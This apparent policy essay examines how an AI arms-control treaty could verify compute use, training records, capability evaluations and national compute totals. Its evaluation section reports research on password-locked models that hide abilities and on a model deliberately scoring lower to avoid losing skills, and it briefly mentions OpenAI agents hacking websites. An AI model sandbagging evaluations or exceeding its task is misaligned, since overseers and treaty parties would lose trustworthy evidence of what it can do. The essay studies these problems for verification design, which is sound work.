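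The result depends heavily on utilization, and the host knows its utilization better than anyone else. If its engineers reached 50 percent, the declared run took only 112 million chip-hours, and the state has 28 million left to use in secret. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors assume the host works efficiently and credit each declared run with few hours. But an honest state with mediocre engineers would then seem to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues propose offering such a state technical help, possibly with compensation if the help would improve a rival's efficiency.

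Electricity meters offer another check, since a busy chip draws more power than an idle one. But training software often discards intermediate results to save memory and computes them again later, so the chips do more arithmetic than the model requires. A state could claim a lot of this repeated work to explain its power use, so the parties would have to cap the amount. They could also compare power use over time with the pattern expected from the declared work. Inspectors would read the meters on site, with the host watching, as nuclear inspectors do with their instruments.

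Compute accounting is not very precise. When Meta trained Llama 3, its engineers noticed that the speed of the run varied by 1 to 2 percent with the time of day. At the example site, 1 to 2 percent of 90 days' output is about 3 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP, several times the amount that the MIRI draft would ban. Compute accounting could probably catch a forbidden run of 10^26 FLOP at a site of this size, but it would be very unlikely to catch one of 10^24 FLOP.

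At a site with only 1,000 chips, 10^24 FLOP would be a third of the 90-day output and much harder to hide. But a state could spread a run over many sites and hide a small share at each, so the parties would have to add up the unexplained hours for the whole country.

For low limits at big sites, the parties need a method that doesn't rely on estimating hours. Scher and Thiergart favor restricting the connections between chips. In a large training run, groups of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas answering a text question sends little data in or out. Inspectors could divide a hall into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast cables inside each group and slow ones between groups. They could check the cables without seeing code. But the slow cables might rule out permitted uses that move more data, such as generating video, and developers might learn to train over slow connections.

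### Re-running part of the work

Compute accounting is useless if a state can make up entries. For example, it might declare a long, permitted run that never took place and use the declared hours for a forbidden one. Inspectors can test an entry by repeating some of the declared work.

During training, developers regularly save the model's parameters in files called checkpoints. The procedure would go roughly as follows:

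1. The host commits to a full record of the run, including its code, data and checkpoints.
2. Inspectors pick pairs of consecutive checkpoints at random.
3. They load the earlier checkpoint of each pair onto a separate cluster that both sides trust, and run the declared code on the declared data.
4. They compare the result with the later checkpoint, allowing for small random differences between chips.

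If 5 percent of the segments between checkpoints were false, checking 60 of them would find at least one about 95 percent of the time. The time this takes depends on how often the host saved the model. Suppose the 90-day run has 1,000 segments and the trusted cluster has 1,000 chips, a hundredth of the original number. Each segment would take nine days to repeat, and checking 60 would take almost 18 months. If the host saved a checkpoint every 13 minutes, 60 checks would take 54 days, but the host would have to store ten times as many files.

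For inference, inspectors could rerun a random sample of users' questions. This takes less compute, but the host has to store those questions, which may be private.

A successful re-run shows that the declared code and data lead from one checkpoint to the next, but it doesn't prove that the host originally got there that way. Baker and colleagues describe several tricks a host could use. It could write "training" code that copies finished parameters out of a file disguised as data, so that the segment reproduces perfectly with almost no computing. It could also join the records of two real runs and present them as one. Only the segment at the join would fail a re-run, and if there were 10,000 segments, 60 random checks would include it less than 1 percent of the time.

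Inspectors have some defenses. They can require the run to start from random parameters and use its data in a random order, both chosen in a way the host can't control. They can also look for sudden jumps in the parameters across all the checkpoints, which takes little computation and might expose a join. Models tend to memorize the data they were trained on most recently, so inspectors can test whether each checkpoint has memorized the data it should have. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that these methods have had only limited testing and that someone may find a new way around them.

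Re-running also can't reveal a run that the host never declared, so inspectors need compute accounting to check whether the declared work left enough hours for anything else. That accounting relies in turn on re-running to test whether the declared work is real.

### Why governments would resist showing the code

To repeat a run, the trusted cluster needs the training code, the data and the unfinished model. Anyone who copied them could skip years of research. Scher and Thiergart expect this material to be among a government's most closely guarded secrets, comparable to the location of nuclear weapons, in some of the situations where states would want such a treaty. Baker and colleagues also consider declarations of how chips are used much more sensitive than declarations of who owns them.

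One proposal is a cluster in which the inspecting side supplies and secures the chips, while the host controls everything that leaves the room. The cluster would take in the code and return a short answer such as "match" or "no match". Scher and Thiergart call a computer that both sides trust to this degree "a tall order".

Different types of chips give slightly different results, so inspectors would prefer to use the same type as the host. A Chinese team checking an American run would need advanced Nvidia chips, which US export rules restrict. Without them, the American developer would have to adapt its code to Chinese chips, which takes work and makes an exact match less likely.

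In the longer term, chips could keep their own records. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a small "guarantee processor" attached to each AI chip that could produce verifiable claims about what the chip had done. In principle, it could show how much training the chip had taken part in without revealing the code. Existing commercial security chips are probably not secure enough for this, so countries might have to design a new one together. If they couldn't agree on a design, two rival blocs could each supply a processor, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. Both sides would still have to trust the sealed case around the processors.

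A training run's FLOP total is much less sensitive than its code. A state can declare it confidentially at modest risk, because it is a single number that the partner may already know roughly.

### What is already public

The EU AI Act already has a version of the two tiers. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model's cumulative training compute passing 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The developer must also keep records of the compute and training time, which the Commission's AI Office can request.

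The public is entitled to much less. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with "systemic risk", while protecting trade secrets, but the list doesn't have to include FLOP totals. The law presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belong on it. A developer can argue that its model doesn't, and the Commission can add smaller models, so a listing suggests a large training run but doesn't prove one.

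Developers vary in what they voluntarily disclose about training compute. In 2024, Meta reported a total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for its largest Llama 3.1 model. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million chip-hours for its V3 model, and OpenAI reported 2.1 million for gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable model it released in August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to have published totals for their flagship models of 2025 and 2026. Scher and colleagues note that only some notable models have confident estimates because public data is lacking.

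Published chip-hours aren't enough to calculate training compute precisely. The 2.1 million H100-hours reported for gpt-oss-120b would come to 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP at full 16-bit speed. Scher and colleagues, using Epoch AI's data, list the model at about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, which would require 67 percent utilization. At a more usual 30 to 50 percent, the total would be 2.2 to 3.7 × 10^24. The developer may have done part of the work in a faster number format, or the estimate may be too high. Outsiders can't tell which, so their estimates are uncertain by about a factor of two, even though this is one of the better-documented models.

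They know far less about a run at a site they have only seen from above. Suppose they can estimate the site's capacity to within a factor of 1.4, and guess that utilization was between 25 and 50 percent and that the run lasted between 60 and 120 days. The highest compute total these ranges allow is almost eight times the lowest. An official figure would therefore tell them a great deal that they couldn't work out themselves.

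### What a published total would give away

The FLOP total alone is fairly harmless. Competitors learn more when they compare it with the model's test scores, which developers usually publish. If two models score about the same but one used a sixth of the compute, that model's developer has better methods or better data.

Competitors can learn from the total that a more efficient approach exists, roughly how much they could gain from it, and whose researchers to hire, but not what those methods are. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a sixfold difference equals about 20 months of ordinary progress.

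The same comparison creates a proliferation risk, because others can learn from it how much hardware they would need. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A state with 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40 percent utilization would need about 2.4 years to match that run. If another developer then publishes a total of 5 × 10^25 for a model with the same capability, the state learns that it could reach the capability in under five months, provided it can find the method. Some governments would start a project because of that number.

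Outsiders can also learn more from a total when they know where the run took place. Dividing 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP by the example site's peak speed gives 36 days at full speed. If satellite images suggest that the run lasted 90 days, utilization was 40 percent, which competitors could take as a measure of the developer's engineering. If outsiders instead know that utilization was about 50 percent, they can work out that the run took about 72 days.

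An attacker who knew how long past runs took might be able to time a strike on the next one to destroy as much work as possible. Publishing a start date while the run is in progress would be riskier, since an attacker would then know when to strike as well as where. The parties should keep each run's start date and site confidential at least until the run ends.

### Exact figures, bands, delays or a single statement

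The public mainly wants to know whether anyone has exceeded the limit. The parties could answer with different amounts of detail.

| What the parties publish | What citizens learn | What competitors learn |
|---|---|---|
| Exact total at once | How far each run was below the limit | The developer's current efficiency |
| Exact total after a year | The same, but late | Its efficiency a year ago |
| A tenfold band at once | Roughly how large each run was | Only very large differences in efficiency |
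| A statement that no run exceeded the limit | Whether the parties claim to have complied | Almost nothing |

The one real advantage of exact figures is that outsiders can sometimes prove them wrong. If a state declares a run larger than its site could have completed in the stated time, something in the declaration is false. But a cheating state would normally understate a run, and a low figure is hard to disprove from outside.

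When a training run's compute is published as a band, a wider band reveals less to competitors. If efficiency improves threefold each year, a tenfold band covers about two years of progress, and a threefold band covers one. One band should end at the treaty limit. Otherwise, a run in the band containing the limit could be legal or illegal, and publishing the band would cause alarm without showing which.

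START's three-month delay would give the developer little protection. At the same threefold annual rate, methods improve by only about 30 percent in three months, so the figure would still be useful to a competitor. A delay of one or two years would protect the developer better, but by then millions of people might be using the model. Delayed publication is therefore more useful for historical statistics than for reassuring the public.

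The single statement reveals the least, and a FLOP limit makes it possible because each run is either above or below the limit. Citizens couldn't verify the statement themselves, but an employee who knew of a run above the limit could recognize it as false and report it. The parties could add the number of runs they had approved and the number they had re-run. They could sensibly publish the statement every six months and the bands a year or two later. Developers who want to publish exact totals, as Meta did, could still do so unless their government had a security reason to stop them.

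### Does training compute still measure anything useful?

Critics of FLOP limits object that the size of a training run is a poor predictor of what the model can do, and is getting worse every year. If they are right, a state could truthfully declare that all its runs were small while building a dangerous model.

The trend in efficiency supports them. At a threefold improvement per year, a run of 10^22 FLOP could match an earlier run of 10^24 in a little over four years. Under the MIRI draft's limits, developers could then reach the capability that the ban was meant to prevent without asking for approval. Progress also comes in jumps. The same 2024 study estimated that the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the required compute by a factor of about seven.

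Reinforcement learning makes the total harder to define. A model produces many attempts at a problem, a program grades them, and the developer adjusts the model to favor the better ones. Producing an attempt doesn't change any parameters, so a state might count it as inference. By a common rule of thumb, producing a token (a word or part of one) takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If the developer trains on one attempt in ten, a state that left out the operations used to produce the attempts would declare less than a quarter of the total (6 of every 26). The treaty should count producing the attempts as training.

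Reinforcement learning is also harder to re-run. The model generates its own data during training, so inspectors can't fix a random order for the data in advance, and they lose one of their better defenses against a faked record.

Finally, developers can get better answers from a finished model by letting it compute for longer on each question, and the training total doesn't include that compute. Scher and Thiergart accept that the size of a training run is unlikely to remain a sufficient measure of danger, and they expect much of the danger to come from post-training and inference.

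Defenders of FLOP limits mostly concede these points. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. A developer can estimate the FLOP beforehand, so a treaty can use that figure to determine which runs need approval and which models need testing. In an emergency, the draft's technical body could immediately lower the limits for 30 days, after which the United States and China would both have to agree to keep the change. The draft would also ban much of the research that makes training more efficient. This ban addresses the problem directly but would be far harder to verify than a limit on computing.

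Inspectors need the size of each declared training run to work out how many chip-hours it used and how many are left over. This accounting doesn't depend on any link between FLOP and capability. Inspectors would still need run sizes if small models were as dangerous as large ones, although the leftover hours would then be more worrying.

The objection is more serious for the public statement. "No run exceeded 10^24 FLOP" might be reassuring in the treaty's first year and mean very little by its fifth, even if it was true both times. The parties could publish the statement with the date they last reviewed the limit and their reasons for keeping or changing it.

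## Results of capability evaluations

If small training runs can produce dangerous models, a treaty might do better to have each state declare its models' dangerous capabilities. Baker and colleagues give an example of a rule that would need such declarations. Developers would have to test each new frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time) for how much it widened access to weapons of mass destruction. If the results indicated an unmanageable risk, developers would have to reduce it and confirm the reduction with further tests before releasing the model on a large scale.

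Two teams that test the same AI model can get very different results without either making a mistake. START's negotiators never had to deal with data of this kind, because two inspectors who count the warheads on the same missile should get the same number.

### Why one model can have many scores

Suppose a model tries to break into a simulated company network and succeeds one time in ten. If testers allow it several tries and count any success, its score depends on how many tries it gets:

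chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model with a 10 percent chance of success on one try has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, and over 99 percent in fifty. If the treaty set its threshold at 50 percent, the model would be well below or well above it depending on how many tries the test allowed. Real attackers can often try again, so a single-try score probably understates the danger.

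A model's score on a capability evaluation also depends on the wording of the prompts, the software tools the model can use and how long it can run. Developers keep training models after release, so a result from March may not describe the version in use in June.

Safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests, often make the biggest difference to test results. Some are part of the model's training and others are separate filters. In June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes it as a version of Anthropic's Mythos model with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. Asking Fable 5 to plan a cyberattack would reveal more about the safeguards than about the model. A thief who copied the model without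 its filters would have something more dangerous than the test suggested.

A declared result would therefore need its conditions attached:

- a cryptographic fingerprint of the model, which is a short code that a program calculates from the parameter file and that changes if anyone alters the file
- the name and version of the test
- the tools, the number of tries and the compute allowed for each
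- which safeguards were switched on
- who ran the test, and when.

A result may be imprecise, because hard tests are expensive and testers run them only a few times. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, reported on a preview version of Mythos. The institute tested the model on a cyber range, a simulated network that a model can attack without harming anyone. The attack had 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. Mythos completed all 32 in three of its ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

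Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of about 7 to 65 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. The test range also had no active defenders, so the result did not establish that Mythos could defeat a well-guarded network. Failures leave uncertainty too, since a model that fails all 30 of its attempts might still have a true success rate of almost 10 percent.

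### Low scores are easy to produce

Under a treaty that restricts dangerous models, a state wants its models to score low. It could achieve this by testing them badly, with poor prompts, few tries and no useful tools. Inspectors would struggle to tell this from ordinary incompetence.

A developer could also train a model to hide what it can do. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, built models that performed well only when the prompt contained a password and otherwise imitated a weaker model. Further training on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability without the password. A treaty partner would therefore want the right to train the model a little as well as prompt it.

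The model may even underperform without anyone intending it, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke and colleagues (2024) gave several models a multiplication test and access to a document about what would follow from their scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, got 99 percent right when the document gave it a reason to do well. It got 34 percent right when the document said that developers would remove the arithmetic skills of any model scoring above 50 percent. The setup was artificial and the model is long out of date, but an evaluation under a treaty would have much the same structure, since a high score would lead to restrictions.

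China's cybersecurity standards committee also names models that deceive their evaluators as a risk in its 2026 AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, according to the analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*.

A high score on a capability evaluation is fairly good evidence that a model has the ability tested, as long as it hasn't seen the answers. How much a low score shows depends on how hard the testers tried to bring out the ability. A state's declaration that its model is safe is therefore weak evidence unless its treaty partner can repeat the test or at least examine how the state ran it.

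Baker and colleagues separate two tasks here. Inspectors have to verify that a state produced the declared model in the way it claims, and then verify the evaluation results. Much of the work lies in the first task, because once inspectors know they have the right model, they can run whatever tests the treaty calls for. With the kind of trusted cluster that inspectors would use to re-run training, a check might go like this:

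1. At the end of a declared training run, the host hands over the model's fingerprint.
2. The host loads the model onto the trusted cluster, and inspectors confirm that the fingerprint matches.
3. The partner supplies test items that the host hasn't seen, and may train the model on examples for an agreed time.
4. The cluster releases only an agreed answer, such as whether the model crossed the threshold.
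5. Inspectors later compare the fingerprint with copies of the model that customers are using.

The cluster running the evaluations would have to protect the secrets of the partner doing the checking as well as the host's. A set of test questions about biological weapons reveals what the partner's experts consider dangerous, and a good set might teach the host something. START's confidential tier, by contrast, protected the data of the side being checked.

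Frequent updates are another problem, because every change to a model gives it a new fingerprint and nobody could repeat the whole procedure each week. The parties would need a rule for when an update is large enough to require a new test, perhaps based on the compute used for it.

Baker and colleagues point out that someone who has verified that a model scores below a certain level still needs a separate analysis of whether that level addresses the danger.

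### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation result contains several pieces of information. The ratings below are judgements based on the evidence in this section, and no treaty or law uses them. The risk columns show the risk of publishing each piece.

| Part | Verification | Public reassurance | Targeting risk | Proliferation risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test took place | Low to moderate: inspectors can ask for the record | Moderate | Very low | Very low |
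| Threshold crossed or not | Moderate if the partner can repeat the test, otherwise low | High if people trust the tester | Moderate: shows thieves which model to steal | Moderate: shows that the capability is attainable |
| Score | Moderate: allows comparison between tests | Moderate | Low to moderate | Moderate: shows which developers are ahead |
| Test items | High for judging the test | Low | Very low | High in biology and chemistry, lower elsewhere |
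| Transcripts | High: show why a model failed | Low | Moderate: may expose flaws in real systems | High: may contain usable instructions |
| Results without safeguards | High: show what a thief would get | Moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate |

#### Thresholds

Defenders get a warning when a developer announces that its model has crossed a threshold. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that it wouldn't release the model publicly. It set up Project Glasswing to help selected organizations protect themselves against attacks that Mythos had made possible. MacCarthy and Schonander report that by July the project had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries.

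Rival developers learned from the same announcement that such a model was possible, and spies learned which company had it. Project Glasswing included no Chinese institutions, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. China therefore knew about the danger but could not use Mythos to look for weaknesses in its own systems. If a treaty required states to announce when a model crossed a cyber threshold, the other country would probably ask for some help with defense in return, such as details of flaws in software both countries use.

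A yes-or-no answer may also be too simple. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons, though it hadn't confirmed this. OpenAI took a similar precaution over biological risks with its ChatGPT agent two months later. A declaration form should therefore offer "cannot rule out" as an answer, and the treaty should attach the same duties to it as to "yes". Otherwise a developer would have a reason to leave its testing unfinished.

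#### Scores

A score is more informative than a statement of whether a model crossed a threshold, because it shows how close the model is to the threshold and lets an analyst compare it with the developer's earlier models. But published scores may reassure people less than expected. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that various evaluations over the past year consistently found Chinese models behind American ones, yet people in Washington kept describing China as catching up or possibly winning. Some suspected that the tests didn't capture everything, or that China had a secret advantage.

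Qian is writing about a race between the two countries, and treaty compliance is a narrower question. A clear rule might be easier to believe in than a general ranking. Still, the suspicion she describes is reasonable because a low score is easy to produce, and publishing more precise scores would not remove it.

Scores can also harm the state that declares them. A low score shows that the state is behind, which it may want to hide for the same reason the British Admiralty hid its low stocks. A high score can provoke a response. In November 2026, according to AsiaOne, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called American labs' technological lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that he said were being used in cyberattacks. If China declared that one of its models had crossed a cyber threshold, US officials might cite the declaration to justify tighter chip controls.

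#### Test items and transcripts

Publishing test questions can make the test unreliable. The questions tend to end up in developers' training data, and later models may score well because they have seen the answers. A state that wanted low scores could instead train its model to fail those particular questions.

The parties should keep current test questions confidential, and the partner should not show its own questions to the host until the test starts. The parties could publish retired questions after a delay, much as the parties to START I released most notifications after three months, so that outside experts could judge whether the test was serious. The delay must start when the parties replace the questions, since an old question still in use is as sensitive as a new one. The parties should never publish questions that would help someone make a biological or chemical weapon.

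Transcripts record everything a model wrote and did during a test. Inspectors need them to understand failures, because a model could score zero if it lacked the ability, refused the request, or a technical fault kept it from logging in to the test machine. But a transcript of a successful cyberattack may contain working code for breaking into software that hospitals and banks use. The parties could release part of such a transcript after the software's maker has fixed the flaw and users have had time to install the fix. There is no equivalent fix for a pathogen, so transcripts of successful biology tests should stay confidential permanently. Inspectors could read them on site, as they would training code.

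#### Results without safeguards

Testers can measure a model's full ability only if its safeguards are off. Results from such tests matter especially for a model that someone might steal, and even more for one that anyone can download, since users can modify it without the developer's knowledge or control.

MacCarthy and Schonander note that almost all of China's models are open source, while the strongest American ones are not. American testers can therefore download most Chinese models, remove the safeguards and measure the result without asking anyone, which Chinese testers can't do with Mythos. China would thus learn much more than the United States from a duty to declare results measured without safeguards, unless China had powerful unreleased models. American negotiators might object to this imbalance, but China could argue that the rule only gave it the kind of information the Americans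 already had.

### What the published reports leave out

When developers release an advanced model, they usually publish a long report, often called a system card, that describes the tests and gives many of the scores. Such reports generally omit the most dangerous questions and transcripts because of the risk of misuse. They may also leave out the exact prompts, the tools and the amount of compute, which are partly trade secrets. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or too little effort by the testers.

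Government institutes often test models before release and depend on the developer for access, so an institute that published more than the developer had agreed to might not get the next model early. A treaty could remove this dependence by giving testers a right of access, but it would then have to decide which of their findings the developer could ask them to withhold.

Publication also comes too late for some risks. A company may spend months using a powerful model internally to write code or help train the next model before it releases anything. Reports tied to a release don't cover that period, and some of the most capable models may never have a general release, as Anthropic's refusal to release Mythos publicly shows. A treaty would need to require testing when training ends or internal use begins.

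### Laws that already separate public and official readers

Three legal systems already divide information about model risk between the public and a government office.

| Law | What the public gets | What only the government gets |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Each large developer's safety framework, and a report with every new frontier model | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports |
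| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A summary of the developer's framework and model report, where this is needed to manage the risks | The full model report, with test results and samples of the model's output |
| China's rules for generative AI | Notice that a service has completed its filing | Security assessments, and details of training data and algorithms |

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of those assessments, including the results and the role of any outside evaluators.

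The confidential part goes to California's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, unless they agree on another schedule, large developers send it a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are in immediate danger. The state's public records law doesn't give citizens access to these documents.

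From January 2027, the Office must publish an annual report that combines and anonymizes the incidents. None was due by December 2026, so nobody can yet judge how useful the report will be. Because there are only a handful of large developers, readers may be able to guess which company an anonymous incident concerns. The report covers incidents but not the quarterly summaries, so the public may never learn what the summaries contain.

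Negotiators could copy one rule from SB 53 almost word for word. A developer may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and explain why, as far as the reasons for the redaction allow. It must also keep the full text for five years. Readers can then see where information is missing, and an official can later check whether the reason was genuine.

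In the EU, developers send more detail to the regulator. The AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Developers who sign the voluntary 2025 code of practice send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, with test results and randomly chosen samples of the model's output so that officials can judge the scores for themselves. The code also asks developers to make a serious effort to bring out a model's full abilities, which addresses the problem of weak testing. The Commission could enforce the Act's rules for these models only from August 2026, so there is little experience to draw on.

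China's rules depend on whether a company offers a service to the public. Zhao explains in The Indian Express that some security assessments and filings may be required before launch, and that regulators can inspect training data and algorithms. The authorities publish lists of the services that have completed the process, but not the assessments themselves, so Chinese citizens learn little more than that a review took place. The new governance framework recommends that developers check safety during training, but it is only guidance.

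Zhao contrasts this with Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside AI companies, with the same access as employees while a model is in training. These evaluators would see failed tests and discarded versions, and would know how hard the developer had tried. As of autumn 2026, neither American nor Chinese law required this. Two rivals are unlikely to accept each other's evaluators on those terms, but each might give some weight to the findings of someone both had approved.

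All three systems send confidential information to a domestic regulator or, in Europe, a common one, but none sends it to a rival country. If the United States passed California's summaries to China under a treaty, companies that had written frankly for an American office might start to write very little. Negotiators would do better to leave the full reports with national regulators and have states declare only a few facts from them, such as the test date, the model's fingerprint and whether the model crossed each threshold. A treaty partner could ask to see more if something looked wrong.

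### Sharing methods before results

The United States and China may begin with something much smaller, their planned exchange of testing practices. The exchange is part of a dialogue that Bessent described as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the next session would take place on 27 November. There seems to be no public account of what the two sides exchanged, if they met.

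MacCarthy and Schonander argued for this approach in July. They want technical experts to meet regularly and share their methods for assessing a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would offer a concession in return for the other's information. They take the idea of "parallel" action from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Under this idea, each country would adopt a safety measure because it saw the benefit for itself, whatever the other did. The countries would not need to verify each other's compliance because they would have made no commitments.

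Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former US official cited by MacCarthy and Schonander, hopes for agreements that would put some limits on Chinese AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. The industry analyst Paul Triolo suggests that the two governments define red lines on matters such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander think the two countries can manage neither until they rebuild a minimum of trust.

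Sharing evaluation methods has practical value for a later treaty. Two governments that use different tests, tools and numbers of attempts can't compare their results even if they exchange them. They would first have to agree on what a reported result must contain, and a discussion of methods is a good place to do this.

Sharing test methods can be harmful even without the results. Red teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, and a technique that gets past the safeguards of one model may work on another. Better ways of bringing out a model's abilities also make it more useful to its owner. The experts could reasonably start with reliability tests, since both sides want better models in this area and the questions are safe to share. Cyber tests could follow, at first without the most effective attack techniques, and biology tests should come last, if at all.

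The meetings also need technical experts. At the May 2024 AI talks in Geneva, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion turned to politics and trade. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the same could happen again if China chose a senior Communist Party leader for the new dialogue and neither side brought specialists.

It would be useful for both sides to test the same model and compare results. If they chose one that anyone can download, neither would have to reveal a secret. If an American team measured a 40 percent success rate and a Chinese team 15 percent, they could check whether differences in prompts, tools or number of attempts explained the gap. The teams would learn how much two honest results can differ, which inspectors would need to know before accusing anyone of hiding a capability. This exercise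 is a suggestion, not part of any announced plan.

Sharing methods alone could go on for years without producing evidence about any secret model. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri suggests a possible next step in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), arguing that the two countries should turn to what developers must do before they release a system. If both governments required a test before release, each could declare that its developers had tested every model above a certain size. The fact that a test took place is the least sensitive part of an evaluation, and the other government could partly check the declaration by asking to see the test record. A declaration about thresholds could come later.

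The planned channel for AI incidents might force states to decide sooner how to handle evaluation results. OpenAI has acknowledged that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks online by themselves, hacked into websites including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how Washington or Beijing could assure the other that a similar intrusion was not a deliberate attack. If a state had already declared that the model was capable of such an attack, its denial would be more believable. But a state could also declare a dangerous model and then blame it for a hack the state had ordered, so the other state would want to see the transcripts as well.

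The two governments may not put their agreements in writing. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that their November understanding about human control of military AI appeared in no written statement after the talks. An informal promise may be enough for an exchange of methods, because either side can withdraw from the exchange. A declaration of results would need a text that defined the test, the model and the threshold. Without those definitions, both governments could report honestly and mean different things.

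## National compute totals

A national compute total is the counterpart of New START's three public totals. Two officials of the same government can give different totals for the same day, even though this looks like the easiest of the five items to declare because it is one number with no test conditions attached. *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* reports that China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) put the country's AI computing capacity at 2,185 EFLOPS at the end of June 2026. In August, the head of China's National Institute of Data Development gave 2.4 million PFLOPS (2,400 EFLOPS) for the same date, according to Internet Info Agency (2026).

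One EFLOPS is 10^18 operations per second, or 1,000 PFLOPS, so the two figures are 215 EFLOPS apart. That gap equals the combined speed of about 217,000 H100s, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's whole site at Horinger. The second official described his figure as a 50.9 percent rise since the end of 2025, which implies a starting point of 1,590 EFLOPS. MIIT had published the same number for that date, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). The two offices have probably begun to count different things, and a treaty would have to define what a national total includes.

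### Which chips count, and for how much

MIIT seems to have changed its method before. For the end of 2024, it reported 280 EFLOPS of computing power of all kinds, including 90 EFLOPS of "intelligent" computing, its term for AI capacity (Chinese Academy of Engineering, 2025). Six months later, its figure for intelligent computing was 788 EFLOPS, according to *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top* (Gu, 2025). New construction alone can't explain an increase of almost eight times the existing stock in half a year. A switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers could, because AI chips handle 16-bit numbers many times faster. CGTN (2026) gives the total for March 2026 in 16-bit operations.

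A mixed national stock converts into H100-equivalents in the same way as a single site's chips, but the total depends on the number format. For example, an older chip that does 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second and can't use 8-bit numbers would count as 0.30 of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. If the treaty compares each chip's best speed at 8 bits or more, the same chip would count as only 0.15, because the H100 doubles its speed with 8-bit numbers. A million of these chips would add either 300,000 or 150,000 H100-equivalents to the national total. The parties could avoid a dispute over this by agreeing on a table that gives every chip type a fixed value, and adding new types as manufacturers introduce them.

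Some Chinese planners are moving to a different measure. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push* (2026), the industry increasingly judges performance by how many tokens customers use. Token use makes sense for pricing but would be a poor unit for a treaty, because the same chips produce more tokens with a small model than with a large one. A country's total could double without any new chips.

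The parties also have to decide the minimum size of site whose chips count toward the total. The EU requires data centers to report if they have at least 500 kW of installed IT power. At the power per H100-equivalent that Epoch AI found for five large AI sites, 500 kW supports roughly 240 to 620 H100-equivalents, far above the MIRI draft's threshold of 16. A higher threshold makes the total easier to compile, but a state could then hold a large uncounted stock of chips across sites below it.

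Idle chips should count if they are installed, since an operator can put them to work in seconds. The case for counting stored chips is less obvious, but if they didn't count, a state could stay under a cap while keeping a million chips in a warehouse. The parties to an AI treaty could publish one figure for installed chips and another that includes stored ones, as was done under New START for deployed and non-deployed launchers. Military chips should count too. Governments can include them in a total without naming a base, which makes a total easier to accept than a complete list of sites.

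Even the date is a counting rule. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), operators whose installed power changes during the year report a weighted average, but they report server capacity as it stood on 31 December. For a stock that grows smoothly by a factor of g in a year, the average is this share of the year-end figure:

average ÷ year-end = (g − 1) ÷ (g × ln g)

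MIIT's total grew by a factor of 2.77 in the year to June 2026. At that pace, the average over the year is 63 percent of the final figure. A treaty with a cap should use the amount on a fixed day, or the highest amount during the period if the parties worry that someone will ship chips abroad just before that day.

### To which state an overseas data center belongs

Amazon, an American company, owns a data center in the UAE, and a Chinese firm might rent part of a similar one in Malaysia. The parties can assign the chips in such data centers to a country by location, owner or user. Assigning them by user comes closest to what a rival worries about, but customers change from week to week and cloud companies don't like to name them.

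The table shows an invented state under two rules, each of which a reasonable negotiator could defend. Figures are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Holding | By location, installed chips only | By owner, stored chips included |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic companies' chips installed at home | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Foreign companies' chips installed in the country | 0.4 | Not counted |
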